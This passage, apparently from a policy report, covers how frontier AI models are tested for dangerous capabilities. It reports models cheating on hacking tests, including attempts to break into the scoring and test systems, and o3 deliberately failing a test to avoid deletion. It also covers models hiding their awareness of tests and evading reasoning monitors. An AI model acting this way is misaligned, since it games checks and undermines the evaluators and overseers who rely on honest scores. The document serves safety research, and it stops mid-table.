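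Governments have begun to set out what testers should do. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that American agencies issued voluntary guidance on securing sandboxes in October. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends using passwords and keys that expire quickly and practising an emergency shutdown.

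Outside evaluations need an extra agreement because the developer supplies a model with weakened safeguards and someone else runs the sandbox. After AISI's incident, OpenAI said it would review how it handles requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and what it expects from evaluators on isolation, monitoring and the conditions for stopping a test.

### Safeguards before the test

A developer normally tests a model first and adds safeguards if the score is high enough. That order doesn't work when a capable model could do harm during the test. The developer doesn't yet know whether the model can break out of its sandbox, and the test may give it both the opportunity and a reason to try.

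A developer has to choose containment based on what the model might be able to do. The Astra models may have reached OpenAI's critical level for hacking, so the company now requires its strictest security for all work involving them. It kept many training runs and evaluations paused until their environments met that standard.

Testing in stages would reduce the guesswork. A new model could start with puzzles in a sandbox that has no network connection. If it did well, the developer could move it to a sealed range. The developer would allow limited internet access only after its staff had checked the isolation and practised shutting the test down. Containment should allow for a model much better than the last one, because a sandbox designed for GPT-5.6 Sol's performance on Zero Energy would have been badly inadequate for GPT-6 Astra.

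Some developers will be unable to run the most realistic test safely before the planned release date. They should then delay the release or protect the model as if it had passed the test, because skipping the test provides no evidence that the model would fail it.

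## Models that recognise a test, cheat on it or underperform on purpose

A capability score is easy to interpret only if the model tries its best and follows the rules, which frontier models don't always do. Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, because it gets credit for a task it didn't solve as intended, while sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) makes it look less capable. When a model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its good behaviour in the test becomes a less reliable guide to its behaviour in real use, though its capabilities don't change.

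Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is the most serious threat to early warnings of dangerous capabilities because it can hide a dangerous ability, while cheating mostly causes false alarms. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, mainly threatens alignment evaluations. A hacking puzzle is obviously a test, but recognising that doesn't help a model that lacks the skill to solve it. Awareness matters for capability tests mostly because a model has to recognise them before it can underperform on them selectively.

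### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. AISI used a language model to read through hacking tests and flag attempts. It had not prompted any model to cheat, but all five did. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates, which for GPT-5.4 means 67 of 475 runs:

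| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Models tried to cheat by searching for solutions online, attacking systems outside the task and probing the scoring software. These are attempts rather than successes, and the monitor may have missed some. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the details of training matter more than ability. In one case, a set-up mistake had made a puzzle impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

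How testers count runs in which a model cheated can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates equals about 16 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. METR considered none of the estimates robust and relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research.

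METR normally counts cheating as failure. That prevents false alarms but can hide an ability, because a model that took a shortcut might have managed the task without one. It would be better to close the shortcut and run the task again. In a hacking test, the cheating may itself be a warning, because a model that breaks into the scoring system instead of solving the puzzle has still shown that it can break into a system.

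### How often models recognise a test

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured evaluation awareness directly by asking 12 models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that some Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests.

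A model that can recognise a test may not mention it. O'Brien reports in *Evaluation Awareness* that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time in AISI's trials but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%. The model may have withheld its suspicions, or for most of its work it may not have considered whether it was being tested.

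Testers have since published several other rates:

| Model | What testers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Privately considered that it might be in a test | About 29% of transcripts |
| GPT-5.5, one version | Mentioned that it might be in an alignment test | 43% of samples |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentioned that it might be in an alignment test | 16% of samples |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Considered that it might be in a test | 96% of runs |
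| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signals linked awareness of a test to a choice | 43% of transcripts |

The first figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures for OpenAI's models come from Apollo Research, as reported by Forkast. The 96% comes from AISI's pre-release tests, as described in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. The last figure is Anthropic's own, and *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares it with 32–36% for three earlier Claude models.

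The rates depend so much on the method and the set of tests that only rates from the same tester are worth comparing. Even then, the fall from 43% to 16% could mean that GPT-5.6 Sol suspected tests less often or that it wrote down its suspicions less often.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to grow as a by-product of ordinary training. OpenAI found that reasoning about being tested increased while it was training models for capability. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes one training run in which the rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. In another, researchers removed every example that mentioned a test from the starting data, and awareness still increased. Developers therefore probably can't remove it just by cleaning their data.

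### How recognition changes behaviour

Awareness of being tested can change how a model behaves. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages into other reasoning lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An alignment evaluation of o3 would therefore have made the model look better than it was.

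In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. This was a quick experiment on one task, so the effect may differ in size on other tasks.

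Recognising a test can also make a model's behaviour look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, with true and false explanations having opposite effects. For example, a model that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real use.

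Misbehaviour in a test is evidence of a problem even if the model recognises the test. After studying AISI's July incident, Järviniemi and colleagues recommended taking such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less trust if the model knows it is being tested, and how much less depends on how much that awareness changes its behaviour. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of tests but giving little or no estimate of this change.

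### How strong the evidence for sandbagging is

There is strong evidence that models can underperform when told to. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites work by van der Weij and colleagues in which frontier models underperformed selectively. In *Propensities Please* (2026), researchers gave a model harmless questions labelled as a dangerous-capability evaluation. They told the model that a high score would lead its developers to modify it, and instructed it to covertly do badly on such tests. Such experiments are useful for testing detectors, but they can't show whether a model would underperform without the instruction.

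Researchers can also train a model to underperform. They know what the model can really do, so they can test whether a detector correctly identifies underperformance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) points out that bad actors could train a model this way too. A developer that controls its own training has less reason to worry about that, unless somebody tampers with the data.

There is much less evidence of models underperforming without instructions or special training. The best-known case is a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which O'Brien describes. The researchers gave o3 a chemistry test and a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then deliberately failed the test, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. But the note gave it a reason to fail, so the case doesn't show how o3 would have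 behaved in an ordinary test.

A future model might not need a planted note to learn that high scores lead to restrictions, because companies publish this in their safety frameworks and the model could learn it from its training data. So far, the evidence doesn't show that sandbagging explains the low scores in real dangerous-capability evaluations. Anthropic found no instances of it when monitoring the internal use of Claude Opus 5. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model has less reason to hide an ability during ordinary work than during a dangerous-capability test, and successful sandbagging would be hard to notice.

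### Reading transcripts

Reading the full record of a test works best against cheating, because a shortcut usually involves an action that testers can see. AISI reviews the transcripts behind its published capability results by hand and, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated them. Asking the model is much less useful. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of the cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

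Sandbagging is harder to find in a transcript, because deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure. Researchers could tell that o3 was failing on purpose because it had written down the right answers before submitting wrong ones. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that this kind of evidence is becoming less dependable. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes. Newer models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

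Companies can accidentally make this worse. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* notes that Anthropic unintentionally trained Mythos and Opus 4.7 against their written reasoning, which may have taught them to write what looks good to a monitor. METR praised OpenAI for avoiding this kind of training, and found GPT-5.6 Sol's visible misbehaviour partly reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

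Testers can also look for patterns in the answers. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that knows nothing should get about 25% right. If it gets only 10 out of 100, it almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Psychologists use the same reasoning to detect people who fake memory problems. But when researchers told small language models to underperform, the models did not score below chance. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) found that one of them mostly favoured answers in particular positions instead. Testers can detect that pattern too, but a more capable model might not leave one. Comparing scores with chance also doesn't work for a simulated cyberattack, where there is no expected score for guessing.

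The labels in *Propensities Please* suggest a better check. Testers could give a model the same harmless questions with and without a label saying they belong to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and leave out the instruction to underperform. With 500 questions in each version and scores near 80%, a drop of more than about five percentage points in the labelled version would be hard to explain by chance. Finding no drop would be weaker evidence, because the model might not believe the label or might suspect a test in both versions.

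### More realistic tests

If models behave differently because they recognise tests, an obvious remedy is to make tests more like real use. AISI, for example, simulates the work of a model that helps with safety research inside an AI company. Testers can use Li and colleagues' benchmark to check in advance how easily models recognise a particular test.

Making tests realistic takes a lot of work, partly because models hold false beliefs. Hobbhahn explains that Apollo sometimes had to change accurate details because models found them implausible. For instance, models were often confused about the date, and one refused to believe that its successor could have any name other than GPT-5. Realism also has a limit, since in July Mythos 5 often concluded that the real people it was dealing with on the internet were simulated. Hobbhahn worries most that any remedy could make models' awareness of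 being tested less visible without making it less common.

Even partial success would help against sandbagging, though. Suppose the model in the waterworks example can break in on 24% of its attempts but deliberately fails whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of runs, its score falls to 4.8%, well below the warning threshold of 20%. But in 50 runs, testers would have a 91% chance of seeing at least one success. They should investigate a few clean successes among many failures rather than just averaging them into the score. If the model recognised 98% of runs, the chance of seeing a success would fall to 21%. It could be even lower in practice, because a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again.

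### Fine-tuning on the tested task

Fine-tuning is the most direct remedy for sandbagging because it doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Training a model to use an ability it already has should take far fewer examples than teaching it a new one. This may be why fine-tuning worked best in *The Elicitation Game*.

The method is weakest for abilities beyond those of people, because it teaches a model to imitate examples. If the best examples come from people who are worse at the task than the model, it may learn to perform at their level, and testers could mistake that for its limit. If nobody has done the task, there is nothing to imitate. Testers can instead reward the model for succeeding, but they must be able to recognise success, and the model must sometimes succeed to earn any reward.

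Fine-tuning is therefore most useful for tests that have an answer key, such as virology exams. It can also work for testing whether a model can find software flaws, because a computer can check whether an attack succeeds. It is least useful for testing whether a model can design a new weapon or choose a research direction, because success is hard to check.

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by teaching it something new, so a higher score doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. Testers could give the same training to an older model for comparison. If 20 training examples raised the older model's score by 3 points and the new model's by 40 (invented figures), the new model probably had the ability already, although a more capable model might also learn faster.

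Researchers also need to know how often a detector wrongly flags an honest model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested this with a contest. One team trained five models, some to underperform on tests and others as decoys, and a second team tried to find the sandbaggers. Most studies are less demanding. *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack* (2026) points out that researchers usually test a detector by building one sandbagging model and comparing it with an honest one. Passing that test doesn't show that the detector would catch a model that had learned to sandbag in another way.

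### Examining the model's internal activity

A model's internal activity can reveal things that the model doesn't write down. Researchers compare this activity on texts that differ in one respect, such as whether they describe a test, and look for a pattern that goes with the difference. They can then monitor that pattern, or suppress it and see how the model's behaviour changes. In an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview that Apollo Research cites, Anthropic found unspoken awareness of a test 6.5% of the time and spoken awareness 0.8% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the patterns linked to awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

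The method can also help find cheating. During Mythos Preview's training, Anthropic's monitoring flagged that a pattern associated with "strategic manipulation" had become active while the model was searching its files for how the task would be scored. The model eventually found the grading criteria.

Signals from a model's internal activity are difficult to interpret. Anthropic warns that the tool it uses to translate this activity into words can produce false details. It also found that strengthening a pattern associated with risky code could make the model refuse to act, so a strong signal doesn't always lead to misbehaviour. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is even harder to detect because researchers must first find the internal pattern associated with it, and most of their examples come from models instructed or trained to underperform.

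Testers can partly avoid that problem by interfering with the network and checking whether the score rises, since damage normally makes a model perform worse. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites work by Tice and colleagues in which adding random noise to a network recovered an ability the model had been hiding. A developer could also run a dangerous-capability test twice, the second time with the patterns for evaluation awareness suppressed. If the score rose clearly, sandbagging would be the most likely explanation, and this check needs no correct examples of the task. An unchanged score would be less conclusive, because the suppression might have been incomplete. Outside evaluators would need much deeper access than they usually get to do this. Apollo, which would benefit from such access as an evaluator, argues that companies should give outsiders the same tools for suppressing awareness that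 their own testers use.

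## Setting the warning threshold and the timing of tests

A developer needs to start acting before a model reaches the capability threshold, so it needs a lower warning threshold. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. It has to allow for how much models improve between tests, how much they improve while the developer prepares safeguards, and how far the tests understate what a model can do.

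### Calculating the buffer

Suppose that danger begins at a time horizon of 400 hours, or ten working weeks, and that a developer tests its models every six months and needs three months to build safeguards. The 400-hour figure is only an example, and no company has set such a threshold.

In the worst case, a model falls just short of the warning threshold on the day of a test. Nobody reacts for six months, until the next test sets off the warning, and the safeguards then take three more months. Models therefore have nine months to improve, and they must not reach 400 hours in that time. The warning threshold *W* is:

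*W* = *D* / (*u* × 2^((*I* + *S*)/*d*))

Here *D* is the level at which danger begins, *I* is the number of months between tests, *S* is the number of months needed for safeguards, and *d* is the doubling time in months. The factor *u* corrects for weak elicitation. It is 1 if the tests bring out the model's full horizon and 2 if they bring out only half.

METR measured a doubling time of 3.6 months for models since 2024. At that rate, the horizon doubles 2.5 times in nine months, growing by a factor of 5.7. The warning threshold is therefore about 71 hours, or 35 if the tests measure only half the model's actual horizon. With METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time, the threshold would have been 164 hours.

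| Months between tests | Months for safeguards | Threshold, 7-month doubling | Threshold, 3.6-month doubling | Same, if tests miss half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 164 hours | 71 hours | 35 hours |
| 3 | 3 | 221 hours | 126 hours | 63 hours |
| 1 | 3 | 269 hours | 185 hours | 93 hours |
| 1 | 0 (ready in advance) | 362 hours | 330 hours | 165 hours |

More frequent tests let a developer set the warning threshold higher, and building safeguards in advance helps even more. The developer then gets fewer premature alarms without taking a greater risk.

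An uncorrected elicitation error can use up the whole buffer. If the developer sets the threshold at 71 hours but its tests detect only half of a model's horizon, a model that tests just below the threshold has a true horizon of about 141 hours. Six months later the horizon would be about 450 hours, so the model that triggers the warning would already be dangerous.

A mistake about where danger begins matters just as much. If danger begins at 200 hours instead of 400, every threshold in the table halves, and the developer has to act 3.6 months sooner.

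These thresholds are close. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. If the longest horizon has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it passed 35 hours in about July and 71 hours in about November. A developer that accepted the 400-hour figure should therefore already be preparing its safeguards. It would also struggle to confirm by testing that a model had reached a warning threshold, because that requires tasks both easier and harder than the threshold, and METR was already running out of tasks hard enough for Opus 4.6.

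### When progress speeds up or jumps

The calculation assumes that the doubling time stays the same, which is least likely when AI is speeding up its own development. If the doubling time fell from 3.6 months to 2.4 just after a test, the 2.5 doublings between 71 and 400 hours would take six months instead of nine. A model would then be at the capability threshold by the next test, leaving no time to prepare.

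Capabilities can also jump from one model to the next. If a developer has seen a new model quadruple its predecessor's horizon, it should set the warning threshold no higher than 100 hours, even if it tests every model. Otherwise, one model could be below the warning threshold and the next above 400 hours. On AISI's Zero Energy range, GPT-5.6 Sol produced no complete solutions, and GPT-6 Astra solved the range in every completed run.

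### Precursor capabilities

Many dangers have no single scale like the time horizon. Developers instead look for a precursor capability, a lesser ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model that cannot exploit a known flaw in a program probably cannot find and exploit an unknown one.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are still behind the frontier, describes a suitable test task as a prerequisite for the dangerous ability, so that a model that can't do it very likely lacks that ability. The model must also fail the task even after the kind of effort, including fine-tuning, that an attacker with the weights and code might make.

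Barnett and Thiergart distinguish three cases. In the intended case, testers see the precursor early enough to put safeguards in place. In the second, the dangerous ability follows the precursor sooner than expected and arrives before the next scheduled test. In the third, the precursor and the dangerous ability appear together, so there is no warning period.

The amount of warning depends on how long before the dangerous ability a precursor appears, and on how often the developer tests for it. Suppose the precursor appears four months before the dangerous ability and tests come every six months, at times unrelated to when either appears. There is a 67% chance that a test falls between the two, but only a 17% chance that it does so at least three months before the dangerous ability appears. With monthly tests, the developer would always get at least three months' notice.

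Testing more often doesn't help when the ability meant to serve as a warning appears at the same time as the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart suggest this could happen if a third factor caused both. Better memory, for instance, might let a model learn unfamiliar software and also carry out a long attack on it. They add that a better elicitation method could raise both at once, so a danger might appear without anyone training a new model.

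Barnett and Thiergart conclude that developers cannot count on precursors. That is a good reason not to treat the absence of a precursor as proof of safety, but a precursor that appears is still a useful warning. Developers can also depend less on any single precursor by tracking several that rely on different skills.

### How many tests, and how hard

The buffer calculation also assumes that a test always notices when a model has crossed the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, built a mathematical model of what happens when it doesn't. They place all dangers on one scale and give tests a detection rate *k* for each level of that scale. If the rate is constant, the chance that the tests have missed a crossing, once a model is *x* levels past the threshold, is:

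*P*(missed) = e^(−*kx*)

The chance of having missed a model one level past the threshold is 14% at a rate of 2 and 61% at a rate of 0.5.

The main illustration uses a scale from 0 to 10, where danger begins at level 5 and models climb one level per period. It compares strong tests with weak ones that have a quarter of the detection rate. The delays in the table apply only to crossings that the tests eventually detect.

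| | Strong tests: missed | Strong tests: delay | Weak tests: missed | Weak tests: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good tests at every level | Almost 0% | 0.5 periods | Just under 10% | 1.5 periods |
| Few tests above level 6 | About 10% | Just under 0.5 | 40% | 1.27 |
| Few tests above level 6, and danger also begins above it | Over 80% | About 1 | Over 80% | About 1 |

The last row is the most worrying because good tests of easier tasks hardly help if there are few tests around the danger level. AISI came close to this position in May 2026, when models had solved nearly all its hardest hacking tasks. Testing only the highest levels also causes problems. When Bova and colleagues put the good tests above level 6 and few below, the expected delay was about one period longer than with good tests throughout. Testers would also have seen no trend towards the threshold, so nobody would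 have had a reason to prepare.

Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the level of current models and much harder ones. They also warn against starting late, because a developer then has to spend more in less time and knows less about how fast the danger is growing.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues explain that the detection rates of real tests are hard to work out. But a developer can easily allow for a missed crossing in its buffer. If it tests every six months and wants the buffer to cover one missed crossing, it has to add another six months, which lowers the threshold in the example from 71 hours to 22.

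### How often developers have promised to test

Early safety frameworks set the intervals between tests partly by effective compute, which accounts for both computing power and algorithmic efficiency. Doubling an algorithm's efficiency doubles the effective compute of a model trained on the same hardware. The third column below converts each interval into months, using Anthropic's example of a normal year in which effective compute grows ninefold.

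| Framework | Growth that triggers a test | Time this takes in a normal year | Calendar limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | 7.6 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | 3.8 months | None |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 9.8 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times | 7.6 months | 6 months |
| METR's template | 4 times | 7.6 months | 6 months |

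The calendar limits were mainly meant to catch improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better tools. A fixed limit allows more growth between tests as progress speeds up. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, six months allows as much growth as almost a year did when the doubling time was seven months. A trigger based on effective compute adjusts automatically. If progress doubled in speed, a fourfold gain would take 3.8 months instead of 7.6, and the test would come correspondingly sooner. A developer should therefore use both kinds of trigger, and shorten the calendar limit when the doubling time falls.

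Newer frameworks leave the timing of tests more to the developer's judgement. Google uses benchmark comparisons, among other things, to decide whether a new version needs another round of tests, and Anthropic assesses its models in risk reports every few months. This can work better than a rigid schedule because a developer can test sooner when a model improves unexpectedly, but outsiders can't tell when a test is overdue.

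Under METR's template, a developer would publish early warning scores, below which it is confident that a model has not reached a danger level, along with its best estimate of how a model at that level would score. The gap between the two is the buffer, which anyone could then compare with the recent pace of improvement.

### Forecasting from smaller models

A forecast can give a warning before the developer trains the model. To make one, the developer trains a series of small models, measures how their scores change with computing power and extends the trend to the planned model. Under METR's template, the developer prepares such forecasts and a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, before each large increase in scale. The safety case has to show that the next model won't cross a threshold for which the safeguards aren't ready, and a third party has to approve the safety case.

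Suppose three small models use a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the computing power planned for the full model, and make uncorrected errors on 8%, 4% and 2% of steps (invented figures). Each tenfold increase in computing power halves the error rate, so the full model should make uncorrected errors on about 1% of steps. If one such error ends a campaign, the full model would complete a 200-step campaign about 13% of the time. Nobody could have forecast this from the small models' completed campaigns, because those models almost never finish one.

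Small models also let a developer test a new training method with little computing power. If a small model trained with the new method performs as well as an old one that used five times the computing power, the developer can expect an unusually large jump in capability and plan extra tests before the full run.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting how AI agents will perform. Some predict a benchmark score directly from computing power or release date. Others first predict a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on human judgements, and then use it to predict the score. Pimpale and colleagues backtested the methods by using only older data to forecast results that were already known.

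Backtesting cannot show whether a method will work when something new happens. Tests on small models may also fail to show how much tools will help a large one. For instance, the Naptime scaffold hardly helped GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% in the original test to 71%.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss to decide when developers should slow down. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a text. To calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower loss means better predictions.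 A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41%, and a loss of 0.69 to 50%.

Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

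*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measures, and not cross them until they have reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be and thinks that current tests may not cover them. At the recent pace, models would pass through that range in about seven weeks, so developers would have to agree on the limit and the milestone well before models reach it.

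Loss is useful as an early warning because developers can measure it easily throughout pretraining and it changes smoothly, without the sudden jumps of a test that scores only completed tasks. It could also prompt developers to look for abilities that nobody has thought of. But they cannot tell from a particular loss what a model could do with a pathogen or a computer network, so they would still need dangerous-capability evaluations.

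Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and agreed that loss helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives some of Kaplan's figures, with ability measured on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

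| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Among GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3, GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss, but it was less capable than o1 and o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. A developer that tested only when the loss fell would have skipped o1, even though it was far more capable than GPT-4o. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A warning system based on loss alone would have missed most of the progress in that period.

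Kaplan also worries that companies would respond to a limit by trying to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and by using the time to find better training methods (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, similarly warn that if a company kept improving its algorithms without using them in large models, it could catch up very quickly once the limit ended, or a thief could give the discoveries to someone else. They still think the limit would be worth having, because it would give people more time and the rules could improve later.

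Losses per token are hard to compare across companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second would seem to have reached Pachocki's range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this problem. Deliberate manipulation is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z and therefore has an infinite loss. They want auditors to check training data and algorithms for subtler tricks.

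### Capability indices and changing trends

A capability index does include the gains from reinforcement learning. An unofficial summary titled *Epoch AI* explains that Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ones. An index also becomes less useful as models solve the benchmarks in it, whereas loss can keep falling.

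Loss and measured capability do not always change pace together. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss broke with its earlier trend while two capability indices did not. METR hypothesized on 5 December that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

A developer also has to decide whether a faster pace will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then benefited from two years of research at once. If so, some of the fall in loss was catching up and could soon slow down. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) notes that the index roughly doubled its pace at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The second speed-up might therefore have happened because Anthropic benefited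 from reinforcement learning later, rather than because AI was helping with research.

The cause of faster improvement matters for long-range forecasts, but much less for the safety buffer. A developer that has just seen models improve faster should assume that the faster pace will continue until the next test. If the pace drops, the developer will have prepared a few months too early, but if it assumes a slowdown that doesn't come, it may have no time to prepare.

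Loss and capability indices are most useful for deciding when to test. A developer could run its dangerous-capability evaluations whenever either measure has moved by a set amount since the last full round, or after three months if neither has. This would trigger tests of a better base model when loss fell, and of a model like o1 when the index rose.

### What to test at each stage

A test belongs before the first point at which the ability could do harm. Few developers can run every test at every stage, but they can divide the work:

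| Stage | Main tests |
|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from small models, and a safety case for the planned model |
| During training | Loss, precursor tests at regular intervals, and simple hacking tests before the model gets tools |
| Before internal deployment | AI research, strategic planning, cyberattack, self-proliferation and checks for sandbagging |
| Before public release | Help with weapons, tests by outsiders and a check of the final version |
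| After release | Repeat tests with better scaffolds and more computing time, and after serious incidents |

Some precautions have to come even before the tests in the second row. METR's template requires protection against theft before a company develops a model that reaches a danger level, because a thief can steal weights as soon as they exist. Testing also needs to start before training ends. gw puts outside estimates of the largest training runs at three to four months, about the time in which the horizon doubles, so a developer that tests only the finished model has used up much of its buffer before testing begins.

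Reinforcement learning can expose a model to the outside world before anyone thinks of it as deployed, because the model may practise with code, websites or other tools. OpenAI admitted after the Hugging Face break-in that its monitoring had not covered all such runs. Testing a model after pretraining and before reinforcement learning would help, but an early version may do badly at tasks it will soon learn. The developer should therefore repeat the tests during reinforcement learning, and pause the run if the model is well ahead of the forecast.

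Tests before internal deployment matter most for dangers that don't require an outside attacker. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough test of the finished model can catch a sudden new ability to help with misuse in time, because the developer can still decide not to release the model. But a misaligned model could do harm while the developer is training it or using it internally, for example by getting past security and copying its weights to an unmonitored server.

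METR's template sets stricter conditions for models that can automate AI research. Before using such a model internally, a company must publish a plan for keeping its alignment methods in step with its models' abilities. It must also have a safety case that the model won't, for instance, sabotage safety research. The safety case can rest on the model's inability to do so, the company's control over the model, or the model's alignment. Only the argument from inability depends mainly on capability tests.

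A company will not want to keep a finished model from its staff for months. It could instead test the model in a sealed environment, then open it to a few closely monitored users, and then to the rest of the company. The tests would still delay internal use, but the company can shorten the delay by building the test environments while the model is training.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A lower warning threshold catches danger earlier but causes more false alarms. If a missed warning would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, a developer should act whenever the chance of danger is above about 2% (1 in 51). The harm from a pandemic or runaway AI development could easily justify a higher ratio, so a developer should often act on evidence that is far from conclusive.

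Changing the threshold shifts the balance. In this invented example, 10 out of 100 models are close enough to danger to need a warning:

| Threshold | Correct warnings | False alarms | Missed warnings |
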